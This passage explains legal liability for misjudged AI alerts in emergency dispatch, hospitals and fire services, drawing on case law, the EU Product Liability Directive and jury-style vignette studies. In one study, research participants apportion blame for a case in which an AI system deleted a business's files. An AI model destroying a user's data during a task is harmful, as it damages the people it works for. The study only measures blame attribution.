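To win a negligence claim, the family has to prove that the dispatcher owed the man a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of a reasonable dispatcher, and that this failure caused his death.

American courts often reject the claim at the first step because they find no duty to the individual victim. In *Warren v. District of Columbia* (1981), police assigned too low a priority to a call about a break-in, and the intruders held and assaulted the women in the house for hours. The court held that the police owed a duty to the public but not to these victims. One exception is *De Long v. County of Erie* (1983), in which New York's highest court upheld damages for a woman's death. A 911 operator had promised her immediate help, but police went to the wrong address.

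California protects dispatchers differently. In *Eastburn v. Regional Fire Protection Authority* (2003), the family of a child injured by an electric shock claimed that 911 staff had been slow to send help. The state's Supreme Court applied a statute that allows such claims only for bad faith or gross negligence. Gross negligence is an extreme departure from ordinary care, so a dispatcher who skips one question on a busy night might be careless but not grossly negligent.

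If the family gets past these barriers, it has to show what a reasonable dispatcher would have done. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent for skipping a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. This resembles the earlier rule for confirming an alert. On the Copenhagen figures, rejecting an alert would be careless under Hand's test only if missing an arrest is more than about 28 times as harmful as an unnecessary full response. Asking about the man's breathing would have taken a few seconds, so failing to ask is a much stronger ground for negligence than rejecting the alert.

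Courts do not apply Hand's formula mechanically, and none has settled how much weight to give an AI alert when deciding what was reasonable. The family would argue that she ignored a warning, and the dispatcher's lawyer would answer that more than four in five such alerts are false.

Causation may be the hardest part of a claim to prove. Courts traditionally ask whether the victim would more likely than not have survived with proper care. Suppose the man had a 25% chance of survival with a prompt response and a 15% chance after the delay. He would probably have died even with a prompt response, so the claim fails under this rule, however careless the dispatcher was. Claims over most cardiac arrests outside hospital would fail for the same reason.

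Some courts compensate for the lost chance instead. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed this in medical malpractice cases. Under this approach, the family would receive ten percent of the full damages, or $200,000, because the man's chance fell by ten percentage points. A California appeals court rejected the approach in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991), as did Britain's House of Lords in *Gregg v Scott* (2005).

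A hospital nurse who rejects a true sepsis alert is in a weaker legal position. Hospitals clearly owe their patients a duty of care, and expert witnesses can say what a competent nurse would have done with that alert. Causation is also easier to prove if the patient was young and prompt antibiotics would probably have saved her.

#### The employer

Even if the dispatcher is liable, she will rarely pay the damages herself. An employer generally has to pay for harm its staff negligently cause at work, and section 825 of the California Government Code usually requires a public employer to pay a judgment against an employee who cooperates in the defence. In Germany, the constitution generally makes the state liable in an official's place, and the state can recover the money from the official only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

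A private hospital can also be negligent in its own right. If it knew that a nurse had forty alerts per shift and time to check only ten, the family could argue that the hospital failed to provide safe staffing. This claim does not depend on blaming the nurse. Records that she reported the problem would help the family's case and protect her.

#### The public agency

Public agencies have further protection for policy choices. In California, public employees are immune from liability for discretionary decisions, but *Johnson v. State* (1968) limited this immunity to basic policy decisions, not the routine work of carrying them out. Federal law makes a similar distinction. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once it ran one and ships relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working.

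If this reasoning applies to alerts, a fire chief's decision to accept a 5% miss rate is probably immune, because it weighs missed fires against false alarms. An officer's failure to open an alert for eleven minutes looks more like routine work. The law may therefore protect decisions that affect thousands of alerts while allowing lawsuits over how an officer handled one of them. That makes a lawsuit a poor way to find out who had the most control, even when it compensates the right people.

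English courts treat the three emergency services differently. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), an ambulance service had to pay compensation because it accepted a call for a woman with asthma and, without good reason, took about 40 minutes to arrive. In *Capital & Counties v Hampshire County Council* (1997), the Court of Appeal held that a fire brigade has no duty to answer a call but is liable if it makes the damage worse, as an officer did by having sprinklers turned off. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), a woman who had called 999 was murdered after police gave her call too low a priority. The Supreme Court rejected the negligence claim but let a human rights claim continue. Rejecting the same alert could therefore make an ambulance service liable but not a fire brigade.

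#### The vendor in the United States

The vendor's simple defence in this case is that its software was right. The family would have to argue that something else about the product made the mistake likely, such as a confusing screen or so many false alerts that dispatchers stopped trusting it.

In most states a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, but American courts disagree on whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), the mother of a murdered man sued the foundation that developed a risk score New Jersey judges used when deciding whom to release before trial. A federal appeals court held that the score was not a product under state law. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot's design to go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. If dispatch software is not a product, anyone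 suing the vendor over harm it caused has to prove that the vendor was careless.

The type of FDA review a device receives can also affect who pays for harm. Under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the maker of a device that has passed the agency's most demanding review is largely protected from claims under state law. The easier and more common route, which compares a device with one already on sale, gives much less protection. A vendor with permission to sell a sepsis alert may therefore still have to pay if it fails.

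#### What the contract can change

Vendors and agencies can divide the cost of harm by contract. Suppose a city's contract makes dispatchers responsible for every final decision and limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, or $300,000. If both the city and the vendor are liable and the city settles the claim for $2 million, it can recover at most $300,000 from the vendor and must pay the other $1.7 million itself, even if a badly designed screen caused most of the harm.

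The dead man's family did not sign the contract, so the limit generally does not stop them from suing the vendor for the full amount. Before signing, an agency can ask for a higher limit for harm caused by the vendor's interface, a threshold the vendor set, or a software change it did not announce. The agency should also require the vendor to keep logs and hand them over after an incident, because otherwise neither side may be able to prove what the dispatcher saw.

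### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, resolves doubt about whether software is a product by expressly including it, whether it runs on a customer's computer or in the cloud. The directive is due to apply to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

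Several of its rules would help the family if the same events happened in the EU:

- The vendor cannot reduce what it owes the family because the dispatcher also made a mistake, although it may be able to recover part of the money from her employer.
- A contract between the vendor and the emergency service cannot limit the family's claim.
- A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.
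- The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.

The last rule could connect the directive to the AI Act. Once Article 14 applies, a family might argue that if dispatchers cannot properly judge an alert from their screen, the screen breaks a mandatory safety rule and is therefore presumed defective. No court has tested this argument. The family would still have to show that the screen contributed to the death, which is difficult if the dispatcher barely looked at it.

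The directive also requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. This counts against the vendor of a detector that misses a fire completely. If the detector raises an alert and a person rejects it, the vendor can argue that the product worked. The victim can reply that it failed to prevent damage because nobody could tell the alert was real.

The rules cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property. A family could claim for a burned house, but a company that lost a warehouse would need another legal basis, such as a contract or national negligence law.

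The directive may also not cover mistakes made when vendors screen alerts. If a camera company's analyst rejects a true smoke alert, the software may have worked perfectly, and the mistake is part of a human service. The directive covers some digital services that a product needs to function, but whether these include an analyst's judgement is untested. The European Commission proposed separate rules to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national negligence law still governs most claims about the analyst.

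Courts may take years to settle these points. Products already on the market before the deadline stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. If a vendor retrains its smoke detector in 2027, lawyers may first have to argue over whether it is still the same product.

### A false alert, wrongly confirmed

When a reviewer confirms a false alert, the claim against the vendor is stronger because the software made the first mistake. The other claims also change.

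| Possible defendant | True alert rejected | False alert confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Skipped a check that would have revealed the emergency | Presented a doubtful alert as certain |
| Employer | Left too little time for each alert | Had no reliable way to cancel a response |
| Public agency | Often immune for policy choices | May face a claim for violating constitutional rights |
| Vendor | Can say that the software was right | Has to explain why it was wrong |

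The constitutional claim arises mainly when police stop or search someone. Individual officers are often immune unless they violated a clearly established right. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city or county is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, so one officer's mistake is not enough. It might be liable if it left staff untrained or had a procedure that let a cancelled alert reach police. The students in the Kenwood lawsuit make both kinds of claim, and no court has ruled on them.

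The closest decided cases concern ShotSpotter, a system that detects sounds like gunfire and has human reviewers check them before police receive an alert. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a traffic stop near the site of an alert, but it also relied on other evidence, including emergency calls and the car leaving the scene. The court doubted that a single alert would justify stopping a car. Because this was a criminal case about evidence, the court did not decide whether anyone would owe damages for a false alert.

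Under the EU's new product liability rules, a student whom police wrongly handcuff at gunpoint could claim only for an injury or a medically recognised psychological condition. The rules don't cover fear and humiliation alone, though national law might.

Many victims of false alerts cannot sue because they never learn what happened. If an ambulance is on an unnecessary trip, another patient may wait ten minutes longer and die. The family will know that the ambulance was late, but probably not that it was late because a dispatcher had confirmed a false alert. Even if they find out, the agency can say that it had to choose between two calls with the information it had.

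A rejected true alert, by contrast, leaves a known victim and a log entry naming the reviewer. Where claims can succeed, liability for rejecting true alerts may therefore be greater, relative to the harm caused, than liability for false dispatches. Under the earlier formula, this would lower the reviewer's threshold for confirming alerts, so she would confirm some that she ought to reject. A jury's sympathy for an identified victim may add to this pressure. Immunity and strict causation rules reduce it in court, but they do not stop an employer from disciplining her.

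## Studies of whom people blame

In the United States, a jury often decides whether a professional acted reasonably. Few lawsuits over AI advice have reached a jury, so researchers give members of the public a short invented case, or vignette, and ask them to judge it as jurors would. Most of these experiments concern doctors, who face much the same choice as an emergency reviewer when a machine's advice conflicts with their own judgement.

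### Following or rejecting the machine

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer surveyed about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. They analysed responses from 1,356 of them, having excluded mainly people who failed comprehension checks. Each participant read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the physician's choice harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that choice. Higher ratings mean a lower risk of liability.

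*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. It included physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts instead of juries.

| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed |
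|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In a 2020 study, participants rated a physician who gave the standard dose 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended that dose, even though the treatment and the harm were the same. The difference was also 1.22 points for the high dose. Giving the standard dose instead of the high one raised the rating by only 0.68 points. Participants therefore judged a physician who followed wrong advice more favorably than one who rejected right advice.

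The American pattern appeared again in the repeat study, but the AI's agreement made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third of the original effect. Attitudes may have changed, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. Among German adults, agreement made almost no difference when the physician gave the high dose. German physicians were more lenient overall, but they came from four academic hospitals and volunteered out of professional interest, so they may not resemble the experts that courts appoint.

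### Missing what the machine found

A radiologist who dismisses an AI flag on a scan is closer to a reviewer rejecting an alert. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people considered two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rate.

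In the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it, although the radiologist had made the same mistake on the same scan.

When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its "normal" results are wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right unless they are told otherwise. A high share of false alerts might help a dispatcher's defence in the same way, but an agency can provide that figure only if it has measured how many of its own alerts are false.

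The same group then tested whether people blame a radiologist less for a missed diagnosis if the radiologist first reads the scan without the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports the results, which appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI flag and missed a brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it twice.

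The second figure is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when nobody mentioned AI, so reading the scan twice may remove most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI. AJMC (2026), a medical journal's news service, notes that a second reading might not help when the AI also misses the problem. The experiment measured only opinions about the radiologist, so a hospital that adopts double reading may lower its legal risk without catching more bleeds.

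Some emergency reviewers could copy this procedure. A dispatcher could record whether she suspects a cardiac arrest before the software shows its alert, although she should not delay an urgent alert to do so. An officer at a separate review desk could not follow it, because she looks at a hillside only after an alert arrives.

### How people divide the blame

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American adults to divide fault among the victim, the person using a generative AI system, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. Each participant judged two of four cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a business's files. Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the study's checks in both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one case.

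An AI system cannot pay damages, so the researchers then removed it from the list and asked participants to divide the fault again. Three participants who had first divided the fault identically in one case divided it differently the second time.

| | Victim | User | Company | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% |
| Participant A afterwards | 10% | 35% | 55% | – |
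| Participant B afterwards | 12% | 41% | 47% | – |
| Participant C afterwards | 25% | 45% | 30% | – |

Participant A moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Participant B divided it among everyone else in proportion to their existing shares. Participant C moved it, along with some of the company's share, to the victim and the user.

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame moved to the user, the victim or both. Much of this was proportional scaling, as with Participant B. After allowing for that, the user or victim received extra fault in 26 of 95 answers. A few points can matter a great deal to a victim, because some American states deny compensation to anyone even slightly at fault.

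In a case about an emergency alert, the reviewer would be the user, so jurors could shift blame from the software to her, which would be one way for a moral crumple zone to form. But Nguyen and colleagues' cases did not involve emergencies, and jurors may expect more of a public agency that trains and supervises its reviewers than of a company that offers software to strangers.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed the developer more than either the human user or the AI. They still thought that removing the AI would have done the most to prevent the outcome, so they distinguished causing the harm from deserving blame for it.

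People who oversee an AI may divide responsibility differently from onlookers. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 participants monitored a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations and chose among six actions in each. A support system sometimes restricted their choice of actions. Participants had less control under this restriction, but they held the AI and its developer no more responsible.

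*From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which people blamed institutions more after an AI-related medical error, unless clinicians had visibly engaged with the AI's output. Having a nurse review each alert may therefore protect a hospital from some of the blame. Dina and colleagues also report that the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often point to developers and institutions.

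### From a vignette to a verdict

The differences between versions of a vignette are more reliable than the percentages. Participants in the malpractice experiments knew that the patient had been harmed, so they judged with the same hindsight as investigators after an incident. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out. Hindsight may have raised the level of blame in every version, but because every version included the harm, it does not by itself explain why the AI's advice changed people's judgements.

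Real jurors also hear expert witnesses from both sides and then discuss the case. Individual votes can be a poor guide to what a group will do. If a court picked 12 jurors at random from people like those in the double-reading experiment, a majority would start out on the patient's side about 94% of the time when the radiologist had read the scan once, and about 47% of the time when the radiologist had read it twice. That is a gap of about 47 percentage points between juries, compared with 22 between individuals. Discussion could then change some minds, but none of these experiments included it.

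Many claims would never reach a jury, because most malpractice cases settle and legal immunity can end a claim against a dispatcher or public agency early. Tobia and colleagues point out that opinions like these can still affect a settlement, because both sides consider what a jury would probably decide.

The vignettes also leave out much of what makes emergency review difficult. The oncologist had no thirty-second deadline, and the radiologist in the brain bleed case had not just seen ten false alerts in a row. A juror might be more forgiving of a dispatcher who had faced both, or might think the dispatcher should still have asked one more question after an alert about a dying man.

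### Do reviewers confirm alerts to protect themselves?

If people blame a reviewer more for rejecting a true alert than for following a false one, she has a reason to confirm alerts she doubts, as the earlier formula shows. Tobia and colleagues' results fit this concern, since participants judged the physician less harshly for following wrong advice than for rejecting right advice. The radiology experiments support only half of it, because participants judged radiologists who missed problems but not radiologists who acted on false flags.

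The same incentive can harm patients when the AI raises no alert. In the brain bleed case, somewhat fewer participants blamed the radiologist when the AI had also missed the bleed than when there was no AI. A dispatcher who suspects a cardiac arrest but sees no alert may feel safer agreeing with the software.

Grayson Baird, a co-author of the double-reading study, told Penn State that such incentives discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI and burden patients with extra tests. This is his opinion, and the study did not measure these effects.

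The closest test is *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), in which six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided which patients needed a follow-up scan. The researchers made up the AI results and deliberately got 12 wrong. In one session they told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that they would not. They analysed only five radiologists' readings, because the sixth had doubted the cover story.

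| | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded scans after a false flag | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Cancers missed after a false "normal" | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

The radiologists followed false flags more often when they believed any disagreement would be recorded. The difference of 5.5 percentage points was statistically significant but small, equal to about two of the 40 decisions that five radiologists made on eight falsely flagged images. Most of the increase in unneeded scans occurred even when the result would be deleted, so fear of the record explains little of it. The difference in missed cancers between the two sessions could be due to chance.

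This evidence of defensive confirming comes from a laboratory, where no patient could be hurt and nobody could sue. None of the studies described here observed reviewers confirming more alerts at work because they feared blame. A hospital could look for this effect by comparing how often nurses confirm borderline alerts before and after a publicised lawsuit or a change in its disciplinary rules. Deleting the AI's results would be a bad remedy for an emergency service because it needs the log to find out what went wrong.

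Telling reviewers that they are fully responsible may not help either. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned physicians in an online simulation to different statements about responsibility and analysed results from 96 of the physicians. For each of ten written cases, physicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from ChatGPT and could then change their diagnosis.

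| What physicians were told | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% |
| They bore full responsibility | 59.6% |
| They shared it equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| Reminders about responsibility when they and the AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made no measurable difference. The drop under equal responsibility, compared with the group that received no statement, could be due to chance. The reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, a large gain, but each group had only 24 physicians. In Skitka's flight simulator, the word "Verify" beside every instruction had not helped. A reminder that appears only when the person and the machine disagree may be harder to ignore, although Liu and Wu warn that reviewers could tire of it.

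### What staff expect to answer for

Emergency workers may act on the blame they expect, whether or not a jury would blame them. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians in June and July 2025. Nine raised the issue of liability for AI-supported care that went wrong. One said that if the AI recommended the wrong protocol, "I'm still the one who's, you know, held liable for it". Eleven feared losing professional autonomy, and two worried that managers might use AI to monitor them or to judge decisions they had made under extreme time pressure.

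These numbers count the participants who raised each subject, so they can't be used to estimate what share of ambulance staff hold each view. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks, regional associations and referrals from other participants, so there is no response rate. Twelve of the 25 were basic-level emergency medical technicians, with an average age of 23 and less than three years' experience. Participants rarely used AI while treating patients, so many of their concerns were about tools they had not yet worked with. The sample included two ambulance service chiefs but no dispatchers.

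*Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* reports interviews about psychiatric care in which physicians were wary of the legal risk of disagreeing with an AI's recommendation, which might make them hesitate to override it. One gave the example of a suicide-risk tool that flags a patient whom the doctor then interviews. Another expected the psychiatrist to be at fault for trusting the machine if the patient died. A doctor who held both views would feel at risk of blame whether she followed the tool or overruled it.

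Clinicians do not agree on who should be held responsible. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* found that most participants in British interviews and focus groups thought clinicians should ultimately bear responsibility for patients' outcomes, but many debated how much also belonged to the developer or the healthcare organisation. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on physicians' attitudes, also found no consensus, and only three of the studies it covered mentioned malpractice.

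These surveys and interviews leave out dispatchers, firefighters and emergency managers, whose legal protection and freedom to override alerts can differ greatly from a doctor's. A fire officer whose chief encourages her to reject doubtful alerts may feel freer to do so than a hospital doctor with more formal authority. An agency could use an anonymous survey to ask its reviewers how often they have confirmed an alert they believed was false, and why. If many say they did so to avoid blame, the agency has a problem that response times and confirmation rates would not reveal.
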